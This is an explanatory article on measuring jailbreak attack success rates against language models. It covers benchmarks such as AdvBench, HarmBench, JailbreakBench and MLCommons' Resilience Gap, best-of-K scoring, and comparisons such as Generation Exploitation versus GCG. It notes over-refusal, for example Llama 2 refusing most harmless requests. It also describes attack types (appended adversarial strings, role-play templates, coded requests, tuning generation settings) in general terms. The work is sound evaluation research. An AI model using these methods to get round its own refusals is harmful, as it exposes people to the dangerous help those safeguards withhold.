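# Measuring the size of jailbreak effects and judging what counts as a meaningful change in robustness

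## What a jailbreak test consists of

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make an AI model give help it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for malware or phishing emails. A jailbreak hides, reframes or pads such a request so that the model answers anyway. To measure how well a jailbreak works, researchers apply it to a list of harmful requests, send them to a model and count how often it complies. They report the result as an attack success rate (ASR).

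That percentage depends on the model, but also on which requests the researchers chose, how many tries they allowed and what they counted as compliance, so two teams can test the same model with the same attack and publish very different numbers.

### From request to rate

A test begins with base prompts, also called seed prompts in some benchmarks, which are harmful requests stated plainly. The tester then applies a transformation, which means rewriting the prompt to try to get past the model's refusal while keeping the same goal. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers most of the common classes, including translation, fictional framing, persuasion and automated search, in which a program keeps adjusting the text until the model complies. Some transformations are wrappers that fit any request, while others need a new search for every base prompt.

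The transformed prompt goes to the target, which may be a bare model or a complete product with filters around it. Commercial targets can change without notice. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) report that one attack's success rate on OpenAI's models fell to about 5% after they published its prompts, probably because of safety patches.

Generation settings control how the target writes its reply. The main ones are the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the maximum length of the reply, and the temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable next word, so repeating the test should give nearly the same reply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the length setting could change the ASR by up to 30% when the scoring relied on matching phrases in the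 reply.

Next, a judge decides whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a rule such as "no refusal phrase appears", or another language model. Most judges return yes or no, though some, such as StrongREJECT, also score how useful the answer would be.

Finally, the tester combines the verdicts into a success rate. If each prompt gets one response, the rate is the number of successful responses divided by the number of prompts. Many tests allow several responses per goal and count the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds. This rule, known as best-of-K, can raise the rate but never lower it.

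Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set the parts out formally. In their notation, the simplest case, with one response per base prompt, looks like this:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\,P_i\big)$$

Here $P_i$ is a base prompt, $\tau$ the transformation, $L$ the target with its settings, and $J$ the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The judge compares the response with the base prompt, not the transformed one, because a model that answers a harmless reading of a disguised request has not helped the attacker.

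Without $\tau$, the same formula gives the baseline rate, which is the share of base prompts that draw an unsafe response with no jailbreak. An ASR of 20% is 19 percentage points above a baseline of 1%, but only 1 point above a baseline of 19%.

### Three ways to state one increase

In a hypothetical test of 100 base prompts, the model gives 8 unsafe responses to the plain prompts and 20 after the tester applies a jailbreak to the same prompts.

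The rate has risen by 12 percentage points, from 8% to 20%. This difference is the figure to use for estimating how many more unsafe responses to expect, which is about 1,200 across 10,000 similar requests. However, it doesn't show the starting rate, since a rise from 40% to 52% is also 12 points.

The jailbreak multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 (20% divided by 8%), a relative rise of 150%. This ratio leaves out the scale, since a rise from 0.8% to 2% also gives 2.5. Its maximum depends on the baseline, since a rate of 50% can at most double. The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or safe responses. In the same test, safe responses fall from 92% to 80%, a ratio of 0.87, which sounds much milder than 2.5.

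The odds ratio avoids these last two problems. Odds are the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of safe ones, so they go from 8/92 (about 0.087) to 20/80 (0.25), and the odds ratio is 2.875. Counting safe responses instead gives the reciprocal, and the ratio has no upper limit. But few people have an intuition for odds. An odds ratio of 2.9 does not mean 2.9 times as many unsafe responses, although the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates when both are low.

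| Invented change in unsafe rate | Percentage points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% to 2% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8% to 20% | 12 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 40% to 52% | 12 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

When the baseline is zero, as it is for some models on older prompt lists, the ratio and the odds ratio are undefined, and only the difference in percentage points can be calculated. Reporting the two rates themselves is safest because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

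### From images to language models

Success rates of this kind come from research on image recognition, where an adversarial example is an image with a small deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) also covers a related problem, turning random noise into an image that a classifier would assign to a chosen class. One step of the method succeeded 75.3% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks, so the result depended a good deal on which classes were tested.

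A year later Papernot and colleagues, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They tried to make the network misread each digit as each of the nine others and succeeded 97.10% of the time, changing about 4% of the image on average. An attempt succeeded if the network output the intended wrong digit, so judging success required no interpretation. They also capped how much of an image the attack could alter.

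Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" output from a language model has no formal definition and that there is no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Whoever designs a test therefore has to choose the requests and the standard of success. Three public benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 provide requests and standards that other researchers can use.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., July 2023) introduced AdvBench alongside an attack that searches for a string of text to append to a request. The paper describes 500 harmful strings, which the model had to reproduce, and 500 harmful behaviours, for which a reasonable attempt at compliance counted as success. The list of behaviours that later papers use has 520 entries. AdvBench gave the field a common set of requests but did much less to standardise the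 rest of the procedure. In the original experiments, most commercial models got one deterministic try per prompt, while Google's PaLM-2 got eight tries and counted as jailbroken if any one of them worked. Early users of AdvBench often scored replies by searching them for stock phrases, but model judges have since largely replaced that method.

HarmBench followed in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and they set out to standardise the procedure as well as the prompts. Their list has 510 behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 combining text with an image. Each tested model generates up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at temperature zero. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judges the outputs, except on copyright items, where a program checks for the protected text. An incompetent attempt, such as malicious code that would not run, still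 counts as a success, because the test is meant to separate a model's willingness from its ability.

JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is smaller and puts more weight on reproducibility. It has 100 harmful behaviours, 55 of them new and the rest from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It sets the temperature to zero, limits replies to 150 tokens, and uses Llama-3-70B as the judge. Chao and colleagues also published the successful jailbreak prompts so others could rerun them, and added 100 harmless requests on matching topics to check whether models refuse too much. The code for their public leaderboard came from RobustBench, a benchmark for image classifiers.

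These choices can greatly change the measured ASR, even when the attack and the model stay the same. For the appended-string attack on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the original paper reported an ASR of 56% on the first 100 AdvBench behaviours, HarmBench reported 31.8%, and JailbreakBench reported 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute JailbreakBench's lower figure mainly to harder behaviours and a more conservative judge.

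### How researchers use these benchmarks in 2026

The three lists are outdated as measures of the state of the art, but researchers still rely heavily on them for base prompts. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted more than 5,700 papers citing AdvBench, HarmBench and their main derivatives. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses AdvBench and HarmBench in its safety tests. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) runs most of its experiments on a 50-item subset of AdvBench and repeats some of them on JailbreakBench as a check.

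AdvBench in particular is repetitive. Golchin and Wetter compared its entries by meaning and found that over 45% were near-copies of another entry. When they removed duplicates at a somewhat looser threshold, 207 of the 520 entries remained. A test on all 520 therefore contains far fewer independent requests than its size suggests, and a model that handles one often-repeated request well is credited for it many times.

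Current models also refuse most of these prompts in plain form. Across ten models, Golchin and Wetter found a mean baseline rate of 3.86% on the reduced AdvBench and 10.55% on the 200 standard HarmBench behaviours. The rates were 1.93% and 11.00% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0% and 0.5% for GPT-4o, and 17.87% and 36.00% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4. *JailBound* (2026) also reports rates that vary by prompt list for a single model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, whose initial rate was 0.9% on AdvBench, 7.0% on JailbreakBench and 15.5% on HarmBench.

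Low baselines on public prompt lists are hard to interpret because the model may be truly cautious or its developers may have trained it on those prompts. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that such training can improve scores without improving robustness.

### Three questions for one number

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that people use ASRs to claim that one attack is better than another, that one model is safer than another, or that a safeguard helped. Each claim involves a different comparison, although the arithmetic is the same.

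To compare attacks, a tester changes the transformation and keeps everything else the same, including the number of tries. The results may still apply only to the targets tested. JailbreakBench includes a role-play template that worked well on the open model Vicuna but failed on every behaviour with Llama 2 and OpenAI's models. HarmBench ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that no attack worked on all of them, though every model was vulnerable to at least one.

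To compare models, testers run the same attacks on each one. A low ASR can be misleading in this comparison, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. In JailbreakBench, Llama 2 looked robust against several attacks, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of its apparent safety came from a general tendency to refuse.

The natural way to test a safeguard is to compare the same model with and without it. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applies six known jailbreaks to all 520 AdvBench items, which makes 3,120 attacked prompts, and adds 450 items from another benchmark to test whether the defences cause needless refusals. The harder problem is that attackers adapt. Chao and colleagues tested defences by replaying prompts that had worked on the undefended model,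 which they note gives only a lower bound on what an attacker who knew about the defence could achieve. One of their defences, a filter for unnatural-looking text, was effective only against the appended-string attack. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar limit when they fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, to resist that attack. Its ASR under the attack was 5.9%, the lowest of any model they tested, but the training helped less against attacks that worked differently.

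## What an attack success rate estimates and when two rates can be compared

Suppose a team tests its new jailbreak on a model and gets an attack success rate (ASR) of 65%, while an older jailbreak gets 40%. The new one did better in that test, but calling it the better attack is a larger claim. That claim covers harmful requests the team never tried, and it assumes that the ASR reflects what makes an attack effective. Chouldechova and colleagues use this example in a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, where they argue that published ASRs often fail to support the claims researchers base on them.

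Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors use those figures to estimate survival among future patients, which statisticians call the estimand. A significance test can check whether chance could explain the gap between two estimates. The test doesn't help if the researchers compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, because those are different estimands and two-year survival will usually be higher. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies commonly make the equivalent mistake, though no reasonable medical study would compare treatments this way.

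### The probability behind the percentage

In their framework, an ASR estimates the probability that an attacker reaches a goal, and that probability has no definite value until someone specifies three things. One is the success criterion, $s$, which says exactly which responses count as undesirable. Another is the goal distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, which says what harmful requests attackers make and how often. The last is the set of conditions the attacker works under, such as access to the model's internals, computing resources and the number of tries. For an attack that gets one response per goal, the estimand is

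$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P));\,P)=1\,\big]$$

where $P$ is a base prompt drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau$ the transformation and $L$ the target. A real test can only approximate this. It uses a finite list of base prompts in place of $\mathcal{D}$, and a judge in place of $s$. If the criterion is a company's usage policy, for example, then $s$ is an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the policy, and the judge is usually a language model trying to predict that ruling.

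A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply that rule perfectly, but the resulting ASR would not measure safety.

On this account, two ASRs are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim in question. The trial that mixed two-year and three-year survival lacks it, however accurately the doctors counted deaths. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR soundly measures its own estimand. A test with a poor judge or badly chosen prompts lacks this validity, even if both sides had the same number of tries.

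Using the same procedure on both sides of a comparison does not guarantee that either requirement is met. For example, training a new model on the benchmark's own prompts makes its score incomparable with the old model's. An identical procedure is also not always necessary. A study of toxic speech in Canada would need different methods for English and French to measure the same thing in both.

### At least one success in K tries

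Comparisons of attack success rates most often lose conceptual coherence because of the number of tries. Under best-of-K scoring, the rate is the share of goals achieved in at least one of K tries, rather than the share of attacks that worked.

Take one prompt and let $p$ be the chance that a single response to it counts as a success. The chance that one response fails is $1-p$. If the tries are independent, the chance that all $K$ of them fail is $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

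$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 392 tries (the number in the paper's main example), the probability of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%, even though each try still has only a 1% chance of succeeding.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

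The formula assumes that $p$ stays the same from one try to the next and that the outcome of one try doesn't affect another. A deterministic model violates the second assumption, so repeating a prompt doesn't raise the chance of success. Attacks that are adjusted after each refusal violate both, because each new prompt depends on earlier results.

It also applies to only one prompt at a time. When prompts differ in difficulty, putting their average success rate into it overstates the ASR for the whole benchmark. For example, if half the prompts have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none, the average is 1%, which would suggest an ASR of 98% after 392 tries. In fact, nearly all of the first half will succeed and none of the second, so the ASR will be about 50%.

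Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by modelling how $p$ varies across prompts. They assume that the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $K$ this gives approximately

$$\mathrm{ASR}(K) \approx 1 - cK^{-a}$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the shape of the distribution. When many prompts have a chance of success close to zero, $a$ is small and the ASR climbs slowly. If $a$ is 0.4, for instance, making ten times as many tries reduces the share of goals still unachieved by a factor of only 2.5. Using 100 tries per prompt, they predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The fitted values belong to one combination of attack, target, judge and prompt list, so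 a tester has to estimate them again if any of these changes.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a hypothetical judge that wrongly counts 1% of unsuccessful responses as successes. After 50 independent tries per goal, it would credit the attacker with about 39.5% of goals even if every response were a failure.

### Generation Exploitation against GCG

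The paper's main example is a comparison that Huang and colleagues published in 2023. Their method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model generates its reply. They compared it with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the attack introduced with AdvBench, which appends a string to the request. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, they reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their attack was more effective.

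The same classifier judged responses from both attacks, but the number of responses generated per request differed. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising one, and the classifier judged only that one. For GCG, they ran 500 search steps for each request and then generated a single response using the final string.

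Chouldechova and colleagues simplify slightly by assuming that Generation Exploitation succeeds if any of its 392 responses would pass the judge. When they reran the experiment, choosing the response with the scoring model instead of the judge lowered the ASR only modestly. With that simplification, the two estimands are

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{GCG}} = \mathbb{P}\big[s(L(\tau(P));P)=1\big], \qquad \alpha_{\mathrm{GE}} = \mathbb{P}\big[\max_{j\le 392}\, s(L(P)_j;P)=1\big]$$

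where $L(P)_j$ is the $j$-th response to the unchanged request. The first is the chance that one response succeeds, and the second is the chance that at least one of 392 does.

An ASR of 89% is compatible with a wide range of success rates for a single try. Suppose the settings made no difference, so that all 392 tries on a given request had the same chance of success. The average one-try rate could then be as low as 0.6%, if all requests were equally hard, or as high as 89%, if each request either always succeeded or always failed. GCG's 31% lies well inside that range, so the published figures can't settle which attack is stronger per try. The authors suggest a fairer comparison that would count GCG as successful on a request if any of 392 strings from its 500 search steps worked, but they report no result for it.

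The problem is in the arithmetic, so it would be the same for a newer model than Llama 2. It also affects larger studies. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 jailbreaks on nine models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. It counted Generation Exploitation as successful on a question if any of 50 responses succeeded, while the baseline asked the plain question once. Generation Exploitation averaged 68% on the five models where it could be run, the third-highest average of the 17, and the baseline averaged 40% on the same five. Since both send the model exactly the same question, the 28-point gap combines the effect of the settings with the effect of 49 extra tries, and the two can't be separated from the results.

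### Other differences in what a rate counts

Two ASRs can also differ in whether the attacker uses one template for every request or tailors the attack to each one, and in whether researchers test the attack on new prompts and models or on the ones they used to develop it. Readers can't rely on the terminology to spot such differences, because "Top-1" means in one paper that any of several tries may succeed and in another the ASR of the single best template.

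The same data can give very different ASRs depending on how results are combined across an attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran an attack that hides requests in a made-up code against Mistral 7B, using 36 settings and 100 HarmBench prompts. The best single setting had an ASR of 81%, the average over all 36 was 16%, and every prompt succeeded under at least one setting. An attacker who knows the best setting should therefore expect an ASR of 81%, one who picks a setting at random 16%, and one with time to try them all 100%. All three are legitimate estimates, but a paper that compares its own attack's best setting with a rival attack's average is comparing different quantities.

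The opposite of best-of-K is to count a jailbreak only if it works every time. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose this rule in *The Great Pretender* because they found that jailbreaks with high published ASRs often failed when repeated. They tested it on a small subset of JailbreakBench with open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one, lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when they made the judge deterministic, so in this experiment the stricter rule mostly filtered out inconsistent judging, and the drop is weaker evidence about how reliably the models complied.

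A model may have a higher ASR for one type of harm, such as adult content, than for another, such as hate speech, simply because the prompts for the first were easier. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two rates to comparing scores on a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They would accept the comparison if both sets of prompts reflected what real users ask a deployed product, because the rates would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in practice.

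### Harmful prompts that are not harmful

Even when two rates estimate the same quantity, the base prompts may not represent the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 questions from *JailbreakRadar* for this problem.

Chu and colleagues combined the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories of violation. They assembled ten questions for each category, some from earlier datasets and others from a language model, and two people checked that every question fell under its category of violation. The models still answered a large share of the questions without a jailbreak. This baseline rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B. By category, it ranged from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI.

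For at least some categories, such rates probably mean that many of the questions were harmless rather than that the models were very unsafe. The adult-content set includes requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that answering these would not violate any reasonable reading of a provider's policy.

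They compared the ten political questions with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including producing campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that answering one question would clearly break the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly fine. Many of the questions ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, without giving the details it would need to do it. One asks about campaign materials without mentioning politics, and Llama 3 responded as if it were about marketing. Llama 3 refused the only question they considered a clear violation.

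This undermines Chu and colleagues' finding in *JailbreakRadar* that political activities had the highest ASR of any category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If only one question in ten clearly calls for a violation, a high rate of answers is weak evidence that the models were breaking the rules. But the audit gives item-by-item judgments for only ten of the 160 questions, and most of those were borderline, so a stricter reader could count up to eight of them as violations.

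Chu and colleagues explain the high baselines differently. They suggest that the people who rated responses during safety training paid less attention to topics that seemed less harmful, or that developers chose to be more permissive on those topics. This could well be true of the borderline questions, but the ASR for these categories would still largely reflect a decision about what to allow rather than how well a model withstands attack.

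Six of the 16 categories have baseline rates of 78% or more, and leaving them out would cut the average baseline from about 41% to about 15%. In all six, the average jailbreak had a lower success rate than asking the question directly. One role-play template scored 0% on Llama 3, presumably because the model recognised the template and refused. Llama 3 answered 39% of the questions when asked directly. An ASR averaged over all 160 questions therefore mixes requests that a jailbreak might get the model to answer with requests that the model usually answers anyway, where a jailbreak tends to lower the success rate.

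The judge is the other main threat to measurement validity. If it makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, two equally safe models can have different ASRs.

### Responses and limits

The argument has become milder since its first version. The workshop paper *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024) said that ASRs "generally should not be compared across time, settings, or systems". The later paper sets out when such comparisons are sound.

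The argument seems to have drawn no published rebuttal, and the work that addresses it directly mostly builds on it. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, teaches both requirements and the 392-try example, and advises researchers to report confidence intervals that account for both judge error and the limited number of prompts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also accepts the argument but puts more weight on what repeated tries reveal. If a model refuses a request once and answers it on a later try, a user who keeps asking still gets the answer. The paper recommends giving the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak and reporting how the ASR rises with the number of tries.

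Feng and colleagues argue that the ASR after many tries is the better measure of real risk, because attackers can automate their attempts. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text had a lower ASR than a rival on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. These findings are consistent with the view of Chouldechova and colleagues, who treat the number of tries as part of the attacker's conditions. Allowing many tries suits an open model that anyone can query endlessly, while allowing fewer may suit a service that suspends accounts after a few flagged requests. Under their argument, a new attack and its competitor must be given the same number of tries.

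Researchers often can't apply that rule to older results. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Correcting a mismatch later usually requires a record of every response. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because existing records were not detailed enough.

They also accept that much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, does not need a rate. Often the aim is to show that a failure is possible or to discover one that nobody had thought of. A single response containing working malware shows that a model can produce it, however many tries the tester needed. The two requirements apply when someone uses the number of such failures to claim that one model is safer than another or that one attack is stronger than another.

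## Paired benchmarks: the same prompts with and without a jailbreak

A paired benchmark measures a model's baseline rate and its attack success rate on the same base prompts. The tester sends each prompt twice, once in plain form and once with a jailbreak applied, and compares how often the responses are unsafe. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities that develops AI benchmarks, has based its Jailbreak Benchmark on this comparison since 2025.

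### The Resilience Gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced the benchmark and named its main result the Resilience Gap. It is the share of safe responses to plain prompts minus the share of safe responses under attack:

$$\mathrm{RG} = S_{\text{plain}} - S_{\text{attack}}$$

A model that responds safely to 90% of the plain prompts and 70% of the jailbroken ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. Since every response counts as either safe or unsafe, the gap is also the rise in the unsafe-response rate. A negative gap means the model gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreak than without it.

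Pairing removes differences in prompt difficulty. Suppose a jailbreak has no effect, but a tester measures the baseline on one list of prompts and the jailbreak on another. If, without the jailbreak, 5% of responses to the first list and 15% of responses to the second are unsafe, the jailbreak will seem to have added 10 percentage points. If the tester uses the same list for both measurements, the difference will be zero.

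For base prompt $i$, let $b_i$ be the chance of an unsafe response to the plain version and $a_i$ the average chance across its jailbroken versions. The gap then estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)$$

A prompt that models easily refuse lowers both $a_i$ and $b_i$, so most of this effect cancels in the difference. But prompts also differ in how much a jailbreak changes the response, and pairing doesn't remove that variation, so two sets of prompts with the same baseline rate can still give different gaps.

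The gap is also a net figure. If a model gives 10 unsafe responses to 100 plain prompts and 18 to the jailbroken versions, its gap is 8 points. The jailbreak may have turned 8 safe responses unsafe, or it may have turned 14 safe responses unsafe and 6 unsafe ones safe. Goel and colleagues suggest that when many responses change in each direction, a model's ordinary safety and its resistance to jailbreaks are fairly independent.

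### From version 0.5 to version 1.0

For version 0.5, released in October 2025, Goel and colleagues took 1,200 base prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety benchmark. They applied every attack to every prompt and tested 39 unnamed open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The share of safe responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a drop of 19.8 points, and all 39 models did worse under attack. A smaller test on five models that accept images as well as text found a drop of about 25 points.

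These averages hid large differences between attacks. Compared with the plain prompts, every attack except the weakest lowered at least one model's safe-response rate by more than 30 points. The rate also rose for at least one other model under every attack except the strongest. The benchmark weighted all attacks equally, so each weak attack reduced the overall gap. Goel and colleagues concluded that results would "depend critically on the choice of tactics".

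Version 0.7, from February 2026, was an attempt to make that choice more systematic. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sorted jailbreaks by how they manipulate the model, using four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. They warned that without such a scheme, an apparent gain in robustness may only reflect a change in the attacks tested. They published no scores because they had not yet checked the judge separately on each type of attack and feared that its average accuracy would hide poor accuracy on some types.

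Version 1.0, released in October 2026, is the first complete run of the method. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 264 base prompts and eleven attacks, and this time they named the models. A response counts as unsafe if it gives the user practical help with the harmful act or, for most hazards, if it treats the act as acceptable.

### Choosing the prompts

Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 prompts from AILuminate's public practice set to 12 models. They kept a prompt only if the judge marked at least two of the 12 responses unsafe. For each hazard, they ranked the remaining prompts by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75. Two reviewers picked 24 of those 75, preferring short, direct prompts that would be easy to transform.

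They did this for 11 hazards, which gives the total of 264. They left out the twelfth, specialised advice on matters such as medicine and law, because a response there only needs a disclaimer to count as safe, and someone using a jailbreak would ignore the disclaimer.

The rule about two unsafe responses gives some protection against harmless questions, of which *JailbreakRadar* had many, because a question with no possible harmful answer should not pass. The rule also removes requests that all 12 models refused, which are probably among the hardest to jailbreak. Removing them would raise the unsafe rate under attack, but it also raises the baseline, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

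The other steps probably make the gap larger. Ranking by safe responses selects prompts that models usually refuse, which leaves more refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Choosing prompts that are easy to transform also favours the attacks. Because the practice set is public, developers may have trained their models on it. A model that has learned to refuse those exact wordings without becoming more robust in general will have a low baseline and therefore a large gap.

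### Choosing the attacks

Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each of the eight categories. Each attack uses a single prompt, with no follow-up. They dropped one from the analysis because the judge could not properly assess the responses to it. It was the only attack in the category called content framing and deception, so version 1.0 has no result for that category.

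Many attacks have settings that affect how well they work. Maple and colleagues tried a range of documented settings on about 15 separate prompts and three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B), then kept the settings with the highest success rates. This makes the gap larger than it would be for an attacker who picked settings at random, and the difference can be big, as it was for the coded-request attack on Mistral 7B. But the best settings for these three models may not be the best for Kimi K2.6, so the gap could understate what an attacker could do by tuning the same attacks to a particular target.

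They also replaced any incomplete or invalid transformation with a valid prompt from another attack in the same category. A real attacker would sometimes produce broken prompts too, so this step slightly increases the gap.

Qwen 2.5 7B was both a target and one of the three tuning models, and one of the attacks had used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the tests. They kept both the model and the attack, and note that Qwen's gap may be too large as a result. They calculate that dropping the attack would lower Qwen's unsafe rate under attack, $R$, by at most $(1-R)/10$. If $R$ were 40%, for example, it could fall by at most 6 points. This limit covers only that attack. The other attacks were also tuned partly on Qwen, and nobody has measured how much that added to the gap.

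### Choosing the models

To choose models, Maple and colleagues ranked the chat models available through the hosting company Together AI by downloads over the previous month, and allowed one model per vendor in each of two size classes. They selected ten but lost two when Together AI changed its service.

The three smaller models were Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. The larger group starts at 31 billion parameters, so Gemma 4 31B is only just in it.

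Version 1.0 has no closed models, partly because their providers' terms may forbid attacks and partly because MLCommons wanted to control who kept copies of its prompts. Adding them could move the average gap in either direction. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, covers four closed models tested in July. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

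### What version 1.0 found

Across all eight models, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% on the plain prompts to 18.65% under attack. The Resilience Gap was therefore 7.57 percentage points, and the jailbreaks multiplied the unsafe rate by about 1.7.

The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points. For all eight to average 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly −0.5, practically no change, so the overall average describes neither group. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points.

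Maple and colleagues call the difference between the size classes preliminary because they tested so few models. The difference also depends on the cutoff they chose between small and large. If they had counted Gemma 4 31B as small, its negative gap would have cut the small models' average from about 21 points to 16 or less. The two groups also differ in more than size. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, dates from 2024, while several of the large models came out in 2026, so newer safety training could explain part of the difference.

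The gaps also varied a lot by hazard. The last column shows version 0.5's gap for the same hazard.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, attacked (%) | Gap, v1.0 (points) | Gap, v0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 | 19.33 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 | 23.51 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 | 22.27 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 | 19.99 |
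| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 | 18.18 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 | 22.26 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 | 23.27 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 | 25.71 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 | 21.34 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 | 15.25 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 | 6.41 |

In version 1.0, the unsafe rates under attack are all within 8 points of one another, while the baselines range from 1.56% to 20.31%. The differences between the gaps therefore come mostly from the baselines. The gap for violent crimes is large because the models almost never helped with them when asked plainly. Under attack, the models helped with violent crimes slightly less often than average.

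Maple and colleagues suggest that the hazards models refuse most often have the most refusals for a jailbreak to undo. They add that hazards with a high baseline have less room to get worse, but this can't explain much here, since even the unsafe rate for sexual content could have risen by almost 80 points. It seems more likely that the jailbreaks caused some refusals as well as preventing others. Each baseline in the table comes from 192 responses without a jailbreak, from 24 prompts and eight models. About a fifth of these responses were unsafe for sexual content and could turn into refusals, compared with only three (1.56%) for violent crimes.

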